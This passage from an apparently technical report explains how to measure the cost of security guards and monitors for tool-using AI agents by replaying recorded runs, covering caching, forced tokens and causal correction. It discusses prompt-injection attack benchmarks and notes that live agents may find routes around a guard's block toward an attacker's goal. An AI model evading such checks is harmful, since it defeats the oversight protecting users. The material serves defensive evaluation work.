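6. Repeat the replay several times, alternating between the defences and the baseline, to measure machine noise.

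If C(d, m) is the total for replaying trace m with defence d, and C(∅, m) is the total for the baseline, the defence's own cost on that trace is

$$O(d,m)=C(d,m)-C(\varnothing,m).$$

The baseline is necessary because the replay program itself takes time. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) ran each component of their system 10,000 times alongside a component that did nothing. The component that searches the agent's memory for private information averaged 241 microseconds per call and the empty one averaged 12, so the search took about 229. They used a mock model to isolate the components' overhead. Their figure of 256 microseconds for a component that asks an LLM to repair failed tool calls therefore leaves out the real model call, which would probably take far longer than everything else.

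Guards that read text can work from stored results, so the tools don't need to run again. Guards in the operating system check file and process operations, so the replay has to execute the recorded actions again. If the replay continues after a guard blocks an action, the events stay the same for every defence, although the defended agent might have acted differently after the block.

### What to store and what to reset

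A guard can work normally during replay only if the trace contains what it normally reads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays AgentDojo's published runs through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. One rule allows a payment only after an approval. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval and the rule fires on every payment. The runs also lack timestamps, so replaying them can't test a rule that allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent.

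Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after and trust domain. The agent program has all of these when it calls a tool, so recording them would add little overhead.

The replay program also has to convert the stored calls into a form the guard can use, and mistakes in this step can change the results. An early version of the MonPoly study treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, in order to catch "acknowledge". But "ack" also matched "Slack" in the names of the tools for inviting and removing Slack users, so 595 calls were wrongly counted as approvals and stopped the rules from firing later in those runs. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful Slack attacks that triggered a rule from 40% to 64%.

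Some guards change their own state as they run. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks who authorised each action and where its data came from. By default, a user's approval covers three uses and expires after 30 minutes. The guard also keeps a list of recent actions that crossed a protected boundary, and asks for another approval if one is repeated. If a researcher replays a trace twice without clearing this state, the guard may run out of approvals during the second replay and treat every boundary-crossing action as a repeat. The researcher also has to set the clock back, because an approval recorded last week will have expired.

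Caching at the model provider can also distort measurements when a trace is replayed through an LLM guard. The second replay sends the same prompts as the first, so the provider may serve them from its cache, which makes the guard look cheaper and faster than it would be on new runs. Logging cached tokens separately shows when this has happened.

### Machine noise

Fixing the events removes variation in the agent's behaviour but not in the computer's speed. In the tests by Sidik and colleagues, the component that searches for private information averaged 241 microseconds when it found nothing, but 237 when it had the extra work of removing something. An LLM guard adds more variation because it can give a different verdict, or use more tokens to give the same one, when it reads the same call again.

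This variation is usually much smaller than the variation between live runs, so replay needs far fewer repeats. Suppose a defence adds 1.9% to the time a run takes. If live runs vary as much as the typical coding runs described earlier (a geometric standard deviation of 1.34), detecting the difference takes about 3,800 runs per arm. If repeated replays of one trace have a standard deviation of 2%, it takes about 18 replays per arm.

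### ActPlane's overhead test

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (not the StepGuard team) used a fixed trace to measure a real defence in *ActPlane* (2026). The defence, also called ActPlane, enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can check program starts, file access and network connections. This lets it catch a forbidden command inside a script, which a guard on tool calls would miss. One of its rules stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change.

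The test replayed 68 tool actions, with 20 shell subprocesses, three times in each setting. With 32 rules loaded, the replay took 1.9% longer than without ActPlane. Building the Linux kernel, a much heavier job that involves no agent, took 6.5% longer with the same number of rules. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

These figures measure the full delay across a workload, not the time per decision. Three trials are few for a difference as small as 1.9%. An ordinary t-test at the 5% level would detect it only if the standard deviation between trials were below about 0.8%. The same test would detect the 6.5% difference with a standard deviation of up to about 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues don't report the spread between trials.

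The percentage depends on the workload because the guard adds time to each operation, while everything else in the run determines the total. The team also timed individual operations, with these medians in microseconds:

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process | 48.9 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| Start a program | 248.3 | 314.9 | 317.0 |
| Open a file | 0.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
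| Write to a file | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Connect to a network address | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

With 32 rules, ActPlane adds about 0.63 seconds to a job that opens files 100,000 times. If the job otherwise takes ten seconds, that is an overhead of 6.3%. If the agent also spends 136 seconds waiting for its model, the same 0.63 seconds is an overhead of only 0.4%.

Zheng and colleagues say the overhead was lower for the agent's tool actions (1.9%) than for the kernel build (6.5%) because the agent pauses for the model between actions, while the build works continuously. But their own estimates don't fit this explanation. They estimate that ActPlane adds between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of a model turn to each tool call, assuming a turn lasts 2–10 seconds. With one turn per tool call, the overhead would be at most about 0.001%, not 1.9%. The replay therefore probably included little or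 no waiting for a model, unless the 1.9% was mostly noise or the recorded actions used far more file operations than a typical call. In a live run with normal pauses, the percentage would probably be much lower. The number of seconds added would be easier to apply to other runs, but they published the overhead only as a percentage.

No rule fired in any of these tests, so the tests measure only the overhead of checking permitted actions, not of blocking them. When ActPlane stops a commit, the agent needs at least one more model turn, and perhaps a full run of the project's test suite, before it can try again. A two-second model turn takes as long as the checks on more than 300,000 file openings. Even a rule that only notifies the agent adds a message to its context, and notifications made up 66% of the rule clauses that an LLM wrote from the instruction files of real projects. A separate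 ActPlane test lets the agent continue after a replayed trace, but it only measures compliance.

### Replays that don't measure delay

The MonPoly study measures only detection. Its five rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a device or its settings. Kekatos and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and on STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of individually harmless steps leads to a harmful one.

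| Recorded runs | Number | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, benign | 123 | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, all attacked runs | 6,680 | 34.3% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks only | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC, on the harmful final step | 483 | 71.8% |

These results show how often a replay would contain a block. No agent or LLM ran during the replay, so they don't show what an agent would have done after a block or how many tokens it would have used.

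The rules may well fire on fewer than 29% of ordinary tasks, because the benign runs probably include some in which the model received an attacker's goal as a direct request. The study counts 123 benign runs after excluding one with no tool calls. The original total of 124 equals the 97 user tasks plus the 27 injection tasks in AgentDojo's first version, and the 46 benign Workspace runs match that suite's 40 user tasks plus its six original injection tasks. The study's filter would count injection tasks given as direct requests as benign because they contain no injection. Attackers' goals often involve moving money or sending data out, so these runs may trigger the rules more often than ordinary tasks do.

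Kekatos and colleagues also measured MonPoly's throughput. It processed 52,000 to 179,000 events per second on the STAC log, and 429,000 to 452,000 when they repeated the same log 10 or 50 times. The longer logs spread the start-up time over more events, so the time per event fell from 6–19 microseconds to just over 2. This drop doesn't indicate a shorter delay in a live run, where the guard receives one event at a time and the agent waits for each decision.

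AGATE's replay of 5,033 events took 0.24 seconds, or about 48 microseconds per event. Zhang and colleagues warn that this figure measures neither the delay of a live decision nor the overhead of a whole task. The replay rebuilds a graph of what happened from stored events, and the guard makes no new decisions. A live decision can also involve waiting for a person to approve an action, which could take minutes.

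In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measure a third quantity, the time it takes to record an event. Their recorder stores each agent action in a log that reveals any later tampering, and it blocks nothing. They replayed five traces from the coding agent SWE-agent, 38 events in all, through five versions of the recorder. Plain logging took a median of 2.4 microseconds per event, and the full version added about 14 microseconds.

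That result is closer to their synthetic-workload result than it first appears. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that the full system adds about 48 microseconds per synthetic event, but this total includes the 20 microseconds that plain logging took on the same events. The full system added about 27 microseconds to plain logging, roughly twice as much as on the real traces. They attribute the lower times on the real traces to events with fewer completed fields.

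The median also leaves out most of the processing time, because every hundredth event in the synthetic test triggered the sealing and signing of a batch of records, which took about 30 milliseconds. Including this step raises the average to about 350 microseconds per event, seven times the median. A deployed system could submit the signed batch in the background, so the agent might not have to wait for all of this work, but the computer would still have to do it.

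### Choosing the traces

None of these studies compared the costs of different defences by replaying the same trace through each. Such a comparison needs carefully chosen traces, because the choice can change which defence has the lower cost.

How often the MonPoly rules fire on benign runs depends heavily on the type of task. In AgentDojo, they fired in 79% of benign runs in the Banking suite, 22% in Workspace, 15% in Slack and 11% in Travel. A bank that used the average of 29% would badly underestimate how often these rules would interrupt its agent. The rate also varied with the model that produced the traces, from 17% to 35% across 22 sets of undefended AgentDojo runs. These differences are another reason for a company to record its own agent.

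Public traces may also leave out part of a guard's normal work. AGATE, for example, uses up approvals, and AgentDojo's runs contain none. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, is a better source of benign traces for such a guard. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so the attacked traces have to come from elsewhere. STAC, by contrast, contains only attacks.

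The traces also need a realistic range of lengths, not just a realistic average. For example, the earlier guard reads the agent's whole context plus 100 tokens of instructions, so its token use per turn grows with the context, while another guard might use a constant 3,500 tokens per turn.

| Traces replayed | Guard that reads the whole context | Guard with a constant 3,500 tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
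| All have six turns | 20,100 | 21,000 |
| Half have three turns, half have nine | 22,350 | 21,000 |

Both sets of traces average six turns, but the guard that reads the whole context uses more tokens on the second set because the long runs add more to its total than the short runs save.

### Weighting benign and attacked runs

Attacks are as overrepresented in public traces as in the live tests described earlier: 98% of the AgentDojo runs in the MonPoly study contained one. A researcher can correct for this without collecting new traces, by averaging the own cost within each type of run and then weighting the averages by expected use:

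$$\bar O(d)=\sum_c w_c\,\bar O_c(d),$$

where w_c is the expected share of runs of type c and Ō_c(d) is the average own cost of defence d on traces of that type.

Suppose benign traces have six turns and attacked traces have nine. Guard A is the guard from the earlier examples, which uses 600 tokens every turn. Guard B uses only 200 tokens per turn, but spends another 15,000 on a detailed analysis once in any run where it suspects an attack. If guard B detects every attack and raises no false alarms, the averages per run are:

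| Mix of runs | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Attacked only | 5,400 | 16,800 |
| 91% attacked, as in the TraceGrant tests | 5,238 | 15,396 |
| 50% attacked | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 1% attacked | 3,618 | 1,356 |

In a test where 91% of runs are attacked, guard B uses almost three times as many tokens as guard A. In deployment, where 99% of runs are benign, it uses less than 40% as many. The two guards use the same number of tokens when about 17% of runs are attacked.

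The exact share of attacks matters little once it is this small. If only one run in 1,000 is attacked instead of one in 100, guard B's average falls by just 140 tokens. False alarms have a much larger effect. If guard B runs its detailed analysis on a share f of benign runs, its average in the mix with 99% benign runs is

$$1{,}356+14{,}850f.$$

A false-alarm rate of about 15% removes its advantage over guard A. If it raised false alarms as often as the MonPoly rules fired on benign runs (29%), it would use about 5,700 tokens per run, and guard A would again use fewer.

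To compare defences for ordinary use, a researcher therefore needs many benign traces. Weighting the MonPoly study's firing rates for 99% benign use gives a standard error of about four percentage points, nearly all of it from the 123 benign runs. For guard B, that would be about 600 tokens per run. Recording four times as many benign runs on different tasks would roughly halve this uncertainty, while another 6,680 attacked runs would barely reduce it.

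## Replaying the model's tokens as well as the tool calls

A replay that contains only tool calls can't measure how a defence changes the agent's model calls. For example, repeating the user's request after every tool result takes almost no work, so replaying the tool calls would show an overhead close to zero. But the model reads every copy in later calls. The same applies to warnings in the system prompt, delimiters, and tool filters that shorten the prompt. Measuring these defences requires a replay that includes the model calls but doesn't let the model choose new actions.

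### Levels of control

| What the replay fixes | What the model does | What happens to model time |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Doesn't run | Missing |
| Matched lengths | Generates new text of the recorded length | Approximate |
| Forced tokens | Runs normally, but continues from the recorded tokens | Measured |
| Forced tokens and expert routing | Also uses the recorded parts of its network | Measured with the same internal workload |

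In the last three rows, the replay can also hold tool delays constant by waiting as long as each tool originally took instead of running it.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a command-line debugging tool that records all of an agent's communication with models and outside services, then replays it without network access. The agent's own code runs again, but every request gets its recorded response. In 250 replays, the median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run. This is convenient for debugging, but the replay leaves out nearly all the delay needed to measure a defence's overhead.

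Stored responses also stop working when a defence edits the prompt. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each stored response by a hash, a short code computed from the entire request, including the system message and tool definitions. If a defence adds a single word, the hash changes and the lookup fails. Matching requests by their position in the run would avoid this, but the system would then return a response that the model generated without the added text.

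**Matched lengths.** NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* describes this method for Dynamo, the company's software for running models on many machines. Dynamo records each request's arrival time, its input and output lengths, which parts of its prompt appeared in earlier requests, and how the agent sessions were related. The replay sends synthetic text with the same structure to a real model or a simulator, and doesn't run the tools. This is enough to test whether a server can handle the load, but a guard can't judge synthetic text.

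Dynamo's timing rule can also hide a delay. Each request starts at its recorded time or when the previous one finishes, whichever is later. Suppose the agent originally waited five seconds for a tool between two model calls, and a defence makes the first call take one second longer. In a live run, the second call would start one second later. In the replay, it starts at its recorded time, because the first call still finishes four seconds before then.

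*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting each request as soon as the calls it depends on have finished and the recorded tool delay has passed. (This is a different team from the one that reviewed 41 papers on defences.) Their tool, XPerf, can match lengths or force tokens. To match lengths, it sends the recorded input and makes the model ignore its usual stopping signal until the output reaches the recorded length.

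**Forced tokens and expert routing.** Matching only the length of the recorded text can give the wrong model time because many models are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so different text loads the hardware differently. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentReplay* by replacing recorded text with random tokens. The 32 experts that the random tokens used most, out of 256 in each layer, handled 78% of the work of reading those tokens but only 14% of the work of reading the recorded text.

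With 32 requests running at once on two graphics processors, the experts' share of the time spent generating output was 16% lower with random tokens. With one to four requests, the two times were nearly identical. XPerf's matched-length mode should be less distorted, because it keeps the recorded input and only the output differs. But even an error of a few percentage points matters when a defence's overhead is that small.

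### AgentReplay

Pan and colleagues built AgentReplay to compare serving systems, the software and hardware that run a model. Such comparisons have the same problem as tests of defences, since a new system can seem faster simply because the agent happened to take fewer turns.

AgentReplay first records a live run. It stores the input and output tokens of every model call, the duration of every tool call, and which calls had to finish before others could start. It can also store which experts the model used. It saves the tokens as numbers because converting them to text and back can produce different tokens.

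During replay, the model reads the recorded input and generates one token at a time. It does the full computation for each token, including picking a token of its own, and AgentReplay then swaps in the recorded token before the model starts on the next one. If AgentReplay changed only the text that the agent program receives, the model would carry on from its own token. AgentReplay also ends the output where the recording ended, even if the model would have stopped earlier or later. Expert routing works similarly, with the model choosing its experts and AgentReplay substituting the recorded choice before the experts run.

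The recorded dependencies determine when each request starts. If a tool originally took four seconds, its result becomes available four seconds after the replay reaches that tool call, and the next model call can then begin. If tools originally ran in parallel, their delays also overlap in the replay. If the model runs faster than before, all later requests start earlier.

Pan and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 50 times on each of two coding tasks, one from the astronomy library Astropy and one from the algebra library SymPy. They used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), but the runs still differed because small rounding differences can change which token ranks first. The table gives the CV of each quantity. Cumulative time is the sum of all model and tool times.

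| | Astropy | SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 9.24% | 28.66% |
| Tool calls | 9.51% | 28.91% |
| Input tokens | 26.33% | 142.21% |
| Output tokens | 43.38% | 103.49% |
| Cumulative time, live | 25.58% | 114.93% |
| Cumulative time, replayed | 0.66% | 1.30% |

On Astropy, the number of turns varied far less than the number of output tokens, so most of the variation in tokens came from how much the model wrote in each turn. On SymPy, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck repeating tool calls and text. The longest of the 50 produced 7.7 times the average number of output tokens.

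By the sample-size formula used earlier, with the CV as the spread, detecting a 5% difference in cumulative time on Astropy takes about 411 live runs per arm. With replay, a handful is enough: an ordinary t-test would almost always detect the difference with three replays per arm. Three would also be enough for SymPy, where live runs would need about 8,300 per arm. (That figure is rough, because the stuck runs make the distribution far from normal.)

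The replay achieves this precision partly because it measures only the difference in time needed for the same recorded work, which excludes any overhead from changes in the agent's behaviour. The fixed tool delays also lower the CV, because they add to the average time but not to the variation. The precision applies only to the trace replayed, so an average over many tasks still requires many traces, though each needs only a few replays.

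The XPerf tests showed similar variation when many requests shared a server. Wang and colleagues ran a coding agent twice with the same requests, arrival times and random seed. The number of model calls for the same request differed by an average of 12.9 between runs, while the average request needed 17. The second run's average time per request was 25% lower, although the system hadn't changed. When they replayed the first run, the time for each request differed from the original by an average of 1.9%.

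### Using forced tokens to test a defence

AgentReplay normally gives the model exactly the recorded input, but many defences work by changing that input. Testing them requires a modified procedure:

1. Record undefended runs, including tokens, tool delays and dependencies.
2. For each model call, build the input from the recorded history, then add or remove text as the defence would.
3. Force the model to emit the recorded output tokens.
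4. Let the defence make its own model calls live, at the point in the run where they would normally happen.
5. Record what changes: the length of the agent's input, how much of it came from the cache, the tokens used by the defence's own calls, any blocks or alarms, and the start and finish time of every call.
6. Repeat the replay with an empty defence and subtract.

A replay with the empty defence is a better baseline than the original run's timings. XPerf's replays differed from the original runs by up to 3% in time per request, so comparing a defended replay with the original run could hide a small overhead or show one that doesn't exist. Two replays are likely to share most of that error.

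The result is the overhead added by the defence itself on the recorded trace. It includes the text added to the agent's prompt, which labels on model calls don't capture, and the time the model takes to process that text.

How much a defence delays the run depends on when its calls happen. Suppose the agent calls two tools in parallel, which take two and five seconds, and a guard checks each result separately in 0.6 seconds. The guard runs for 1.2 seconds in total but delays the next model call by only 0.6 seconds, because it can check the first result while the agent waits for the second. A guard that checks a tool call before the tool starts delays the run by its full running time. A replay that only sums the guard's processing time would not show this difference.

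Defences that only retrain the model, such as SecAlign, make runs longer through refusals and retries. Forcing the tokens prevents both, so the measured own cost of these defences is zero per run.

A block is harder to replay because the recorded tokens may no longer follow from what the agent would have received. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which compares alternative rules on recorded runs, treats a replay as supported only if the recording contains everything the alternative decision depends on. By that standard, a replay is unsupported after a block that needs a new model response. Forcing the recorded tokens can keep the replay going, but the result no longer predicts the defended run.

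### Prompt caching

When a model reads a token, it computes intermediate results that it needs for every later token. A provider can save these results and reuse them if the next call begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it suits agents because each call normally repeats the previous context and adds new text to the end.

The match has to start at the first token and be exact. The results for each token depend on everything before it, so a change near the start makes all later results unusable, even if the later text is the same. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, so the results for the tools and system prompt can still be reused after an edit to an early message, but nothing can be reused after a change to the tools.

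The research agent DeerFlow puts the current time at the start of its system prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that less than 1% of its input came from the cache. Removing the time raised this to about 30% when the server wasn't busy. A defence that put a new random delimiter in the system prompt for every call would reduce caching in the same way.

The next table applies Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, listed earlier, to the six-turn example agent. Without a defence, the agent writes 4,500 tokens to the cache and reads 15,000 from it, so its input costs 2.55 cents. The replay forces the same output in every row. The calculation assumes that the prompts are long enough to cache and that the program uses automatic caching, which saves the context up to the end of each request.

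| What the defence does | Change in input tokens | Change in input price |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed 50-token warning to the system prompt | +1.5% | +1.2% |
| Adds a 50-token reminder after every tool result and keeps every copy | +3.8% | +5.3% |
| Keeps only one 50-token reminder and moves it to the end each turn | +1.3% | +99% |
| Deletes 50 tokens from the first tool result before the fifth call | −0.5% | +27% |
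| Removes 1,000 tokens of tool descriptions before the run | −31% | −24% |
| Removes the same descriptions before the fourth call | −15% | +35% |
| Puts a new 20-token marker in the system prompt for every call | +0.6% | +285% |

The deletion in the fourth row shows how a defence can lower token use but raise the price. Before the fifth call, the context has 4,000 tokens, of which 3,500 would normally come from the cache at $0.20 per million. After the deletion, only the 2,000-token starting prompt matches the cache, so the provider has to process and save the other 1,950 tokens again at $5 per million. The price of that call's input rises from 0.32 to 1.02 cents.

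Moving a single reminder costs even more than keeping every copy, although it uses fewer tokens. Anthropic's system looks for a saved context that matches the start of the new one. From the second call on, every saved context ends with the reminder, so none of them matches once the program has moved it. Only the starting prompt from the first call can be reused. The developer can fix this by having the system save the context just before the reminder, which reduces the cost increase from 99% to about 4%. A replay that counts only tokens would show neither the problem nor the effect of the fix.

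With a new marker for every call, the whole context is new each time. Caching then raises the cost of the input from 7.8 to 9.8 cents, because writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input.

The timing of the tool filter matters because changing the tool definitions invalidates the cache for everything after them, as Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains. OpenAI advises developers to keep all the definitions in the prompt and use a separate setting to restrict which tools the model may call. A filter that works this way preserves the cache but doesn't save tokens by shortening the prompt.

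Caching also makes a separate guard more expensive relative to the agent. The earlier 600-token guard adds 18% to the agent's input tokens. If it runs on Opus 5.5 without caching, it adds 1.44 cents, or 56% of the agent's input price, because most of the agent's tokens are discounted and the guard's aren't. Short guard prompts are often ineligible for caching, which requires at least 1,024 tokens on recent OpenAI models. Using a cheaper model can more than offset the lost discount. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, the same guard would add only 1.4% to the agent's input price.

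A delay alone can also raise the cost. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, including the time the model spends generating its answer. If the model takes four minutes to answer, the next call has to start within about a minute to use the cache. Suppose a guard then waits two minutes for a person to approve an action, in a run that carries forward 126,180 tokens, the median in the TraceLab traces. Reading that context from the cache would have cost 2.5 cents, but the cache has expired, so processing and saving the context again costs 63 cents. The guard adds about 61 cents to the bill without using any tokens itself. To capture this, a replay has to wait through the recorded tool delays in real time.

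Each replay also needs its own cache, so that it doesn't get a discount on text that an earlier replay cached. Anthropic's own service keeps a separate cache for each workspace in an account, and OpenAI lets developers separate requests with a cache key.

### Practical limits

**Hosted models.** AgentReplay works with vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and XPerf's forced-token mode needs a modified version of vLLM. A researcher can't make such changes when a provider runs the model on its own servers.

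A researcher can measure the price without forcing tokens, by sending each recorded context with the defence's changes and limiting the model to a very short answer. The next request contains the recorded answer instead of the new one. Anthropic caches the request and not the response, so the short answer doesn't affect what the next call can reuse. The service reports how many tokens it read from the cache, wrote to it and processed normally. The price of the run is the price of those tokens plus the price of the recorded output tokens.

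This method doesn't measure the time a full answer would take. The researcher could match lengths if the service allows it, or run the replay on an open model. Neither gives the hosted model's exact delay, which also depends on how busy the provider is.

Models divide text into tokens differently, so a second model can't always use the recorded token IDs. Pan and colleagues recorded a run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a SymPy task and replayed it on the smaller Qwen model from their other tests. They converted the text to Qwen's tokens once and used that sequence in every replay. All 132 turns were preserved, and the replays took an average of 261 seconds, with a coefficient of variation of 0.45%.

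The converted run may contain a different number of tokens, so its total can't be used to estimate DeepSeek's token use or price. The researcher can still use it to measure how much a defence adds on Qwen if the defended and undefended replays use the same conversion. Each model has its own experts, so the researcher has to record expert choices on the model that will run the replay.

Replaying a tool call could have real consequences, such as a second payment or email. AgentReplay avoids this by waiting for the recorded duration instead of calling the tool. That doesn't work for guards in the operating system, which need the tools to run, and the fixed delays hide any slowdown that a sandbox causes. Tests of these defences need an isolated copy of the original environment.

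The starting state has to match as well. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that replays the first part of a run from stored results and then lets the agents continue live. Its guarantee for the replayed part holds only if the researcher resets, isolates or restores the relevant outside state. For example, if the recorded agent had deleted a file, the stored result would show the deletion, but the file would still exist in a fresh copy of the environment. The first live command could then fail, or succeed when it shouldn't, and any extra turns this caused would look like an effect of the defence.

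## When the defence would have changed the trace

Even a replay that restores every file and forces every token can give the wrong answer if the defence would have changed what the agent did. Engineers who simulate computer networks have the same problem. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumption that the thing being tested would not have changed the replayed trace the "exogenous trace assumption".

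Their causal diagram has four quantities. The intervention a is the decision of the new component, such as a guard's verdict. The trace m is the recorded behaviour of the rest of the system, o is the state of the component under test, and u stands for hidden conditions that affect the trace but that nobody recorded. Arrows run from u to m, from m to o, and from a to o. In ordinary replay there is no arrow from a to m, and its absence is the exogenous trace assumption. CausalSim adds the arrow, so that at each step t

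$$m_t=F_{\text{trace}}(a_t,u_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=F_{\text{system}}(o_t,m_t,a_t).$$

For a guarded agent, m is what the agent and its tools do after the guard's verdict, and u includes the data behind the tools and the model's random choices. If the guard lets a call through unchanged, m is the same as with no guard. If the guard blocks the call, the agent receives an error message instead of a result, and its next step may differ from the recorded one.

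### A test with video streaming

A video player downloads a film in short chunks. An algorithm picks the quality of each chunk, and playback stalls if chunks arrive too slowly. To test a new algorithm, engineers often replay the download speeds recorded in past sessions. But those speeds depend partly on the old algorithm's choices. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so small, low-quality chunks may download at lower speeds than larger ones would on the same connection.

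Puffer, a public streaming service for experiments, randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms. Alomar and colleagues used over 230,000 of its sessions from July 2020 to June 2021. For each of three algorithms, they left out its sessions, predicted its results from the traces of the other four, and compared the prediction with the recorded results.

| Method | What it does with the recorded speeds | Error in the predicted stall rate |
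|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | Uses them unchanged | 49–68% |
| Supervised learning | Feeds them to a neural network trained on past sessions | 29–187% |
| CausalSim | Adjusts them for the new algorithm's choices | 2–28% |

In the detailed results for one algorithm, the two simpler methods did well only with traces from an algorithm that performed similarly. The neural network had the same bias as ordinary replay because it also took the recorded speeds as given.

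The error can also reverse a ranking. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to retune the algorithm BOLA1, which had stalled 82% more than its rival BBA. Ordinary replay predicted that the retuned version would still stall 34% more than BBA. When they deployed the retuned version on Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more than it did. CausalSim had predicted that BBA would stall 58% more, although for an earlier group of users.

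### What the correction needs

CausalSim infers the hidden conditions behind each trace, then predicts the trace that different decisions would have produced. In the simplest case, download speed is a factor for chunk size multiplied by a factor for the connection. If sessions are assigned to large or small chunks at random, the average connection is about the same in both groups, so the ratio of their average speeds gives the effect of chunk size. If large chunks average 6 megabits per second and small ones 4, a session that recorded 3 with small chunks would have recorded about 4.5 with large ones.

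This requires data from randomly assigned algorithms that differ enough from one another. Agent benchmarks can easily provide this, since a researcher can run every defence on every task. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) also randomises within runs. In three agent benchmarks, a coin flip at each eligible point decides whether to intervene, for example by reviewing a tool call. A researcher can use the resulting data to predict how a rule for when to intervene would perform. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predictions were close to the results of running each rule live many times, and took far less computation. A researcher could use the same design with tokens as the outcome. Company logs usually don't support such predictions, because the company did not turn its guard on and off at random. *agent-risk* (2026), which predicts the effects of changes to an agent from its logs, has this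 limitation.

CausalSim's other requirements are harder to meet with agents. The intervention must not change the hidden conditions, just as one viewer's choice of video quality doesn't change the network's capacity. But a guard that stops an agent from deleting a file changes which files are available to later tool calls. The method also needs a simple mathematical relation between decisions and traces. A constant factor can relate two download speeds, but not a tool call and the one the agent would have made after a refusal.

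Another standard correction gives more weight to recorded runs that the new system would be more likely to produce. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which studies agents that switch models partway through a run, explains why this fails over 50 steps. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so a few runs soon carry nearly all the weight. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of repeating each recorded action would repeat all 50 in about one run out of 200. The problem is worse in practice because a model can write the same action in many ways. In that study, after an early switch to a stronger model, the agent departed from the recording almost immediately.

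### Which defences satisfy the assumption

A passive monitor such as AgentSpy satisfies the assumption that the defence would not have changed the trace, unless it slows a tool so much that the tool hits a time limit.

A guard leaves the trace unchanged until its first block or edit, provided the agent doesn't know about it. *agent-risk* tested a gate that can abort a run. When the agent wasn't told about the gate, the live results were compatible with a replay of the logs. When the agent was told about it in the prompt, more runs aborted than the replay had predicted, on the same tasks and seeds. A company that tells its agent about a guard should therefore record its traces with that notice in the prompt and the guard switched off.

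Tool selection changes the first model call, because the model receives a different list of tools. A separate planner replaces the agent loop from the start. A defence-trained model has different probabilities for its first output token. With these defences, the agent might not have followed any part of the recorded run.

| Defence | When the trace can first change | What replay can price | What replay can't price |
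|---|---|---|---|
| Passive monitor | Never, unless a tool times out | All of its overhead | – |
| Guard that the prompt doesn't mention | After its first block or edit | Checks up to that point | Retries, detours, early endings and the checks that follow |
| Operating-system enforcement | After its first refusal | Overhead on permitted operations | The agent's reaction to a refusal |
| Repeated user request | At the second model call | The added text, if the replay forces the tokens | Extra or missing turns |
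| Warning in the system prompt | At the first model call | The added text, if the replay forces the tokens | Extra or missing turns |
| Tool filter | At the first model call | The selection call and the shorter prompts on the recorded turns | Detours around a missing tool |
| Separate planner | At the first model call | One planning call for the recorded request | Carrying out and revising the plan |
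| Defence-trained model | At the first output token | The same tokens on the new model, if the replay forces them | Refusals, failed calls and retries |

The third column lists the defence's direct effects on the recorded trace. These entries remain valid if the defended agent would have acted differently, but their sum is then no longer the cost of a defended run.

### Blocks in recorded AgentDojo runs

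Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, replayed GPT-4o's published AgentDojo runs through a guard. Before the agent reads any tool result, an LLM writes a plan listing the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments, and the order in which they may run. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan. An optional second LLM, the guardian, reviews the calls that fail the check and can let them through.

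Replay suits the guard's own work. Writing the plan took a median of 3.6 seconds per task, and each check took 5.7 microseconds. On 76 benign tasks, the code flagged 73 of about 275 calls. Each review by the guardian used about 2,190 tokens and took a median of 3.6 seconds, which comes to roughly 2,100 tokens and 3.5 seconds per task. (Shavit doesn't report the tokens used to write the plans.)

The guardian let 23 of the 73 calls through and withheld the other 50. The recordings don't contain what the agent would have done after a refusal. If each refusal caused one extra turn of 5,000 input tokens, they would add about 3,300 tokens per task, more than the guardian uses. If the agent gave up instead, many of those runs would be shorter than the recorded ones.

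Shavit acknowledges that the replay overstates security, because a live agent might find a way around a block. It also understates how many tasks the agent would complete, because it counts every blocked task as a failure although the agent might adapt. Both reactions take extra turns, so a token count that ignores them is too low. Other reactions push the count the other way:

| What the live agent does after a block | Error if the replay continues with the recorded events | Error if the replay ends at the block |
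|---|---|---|
| Tries another route to the attacker's goal | Usually too low | Too low |
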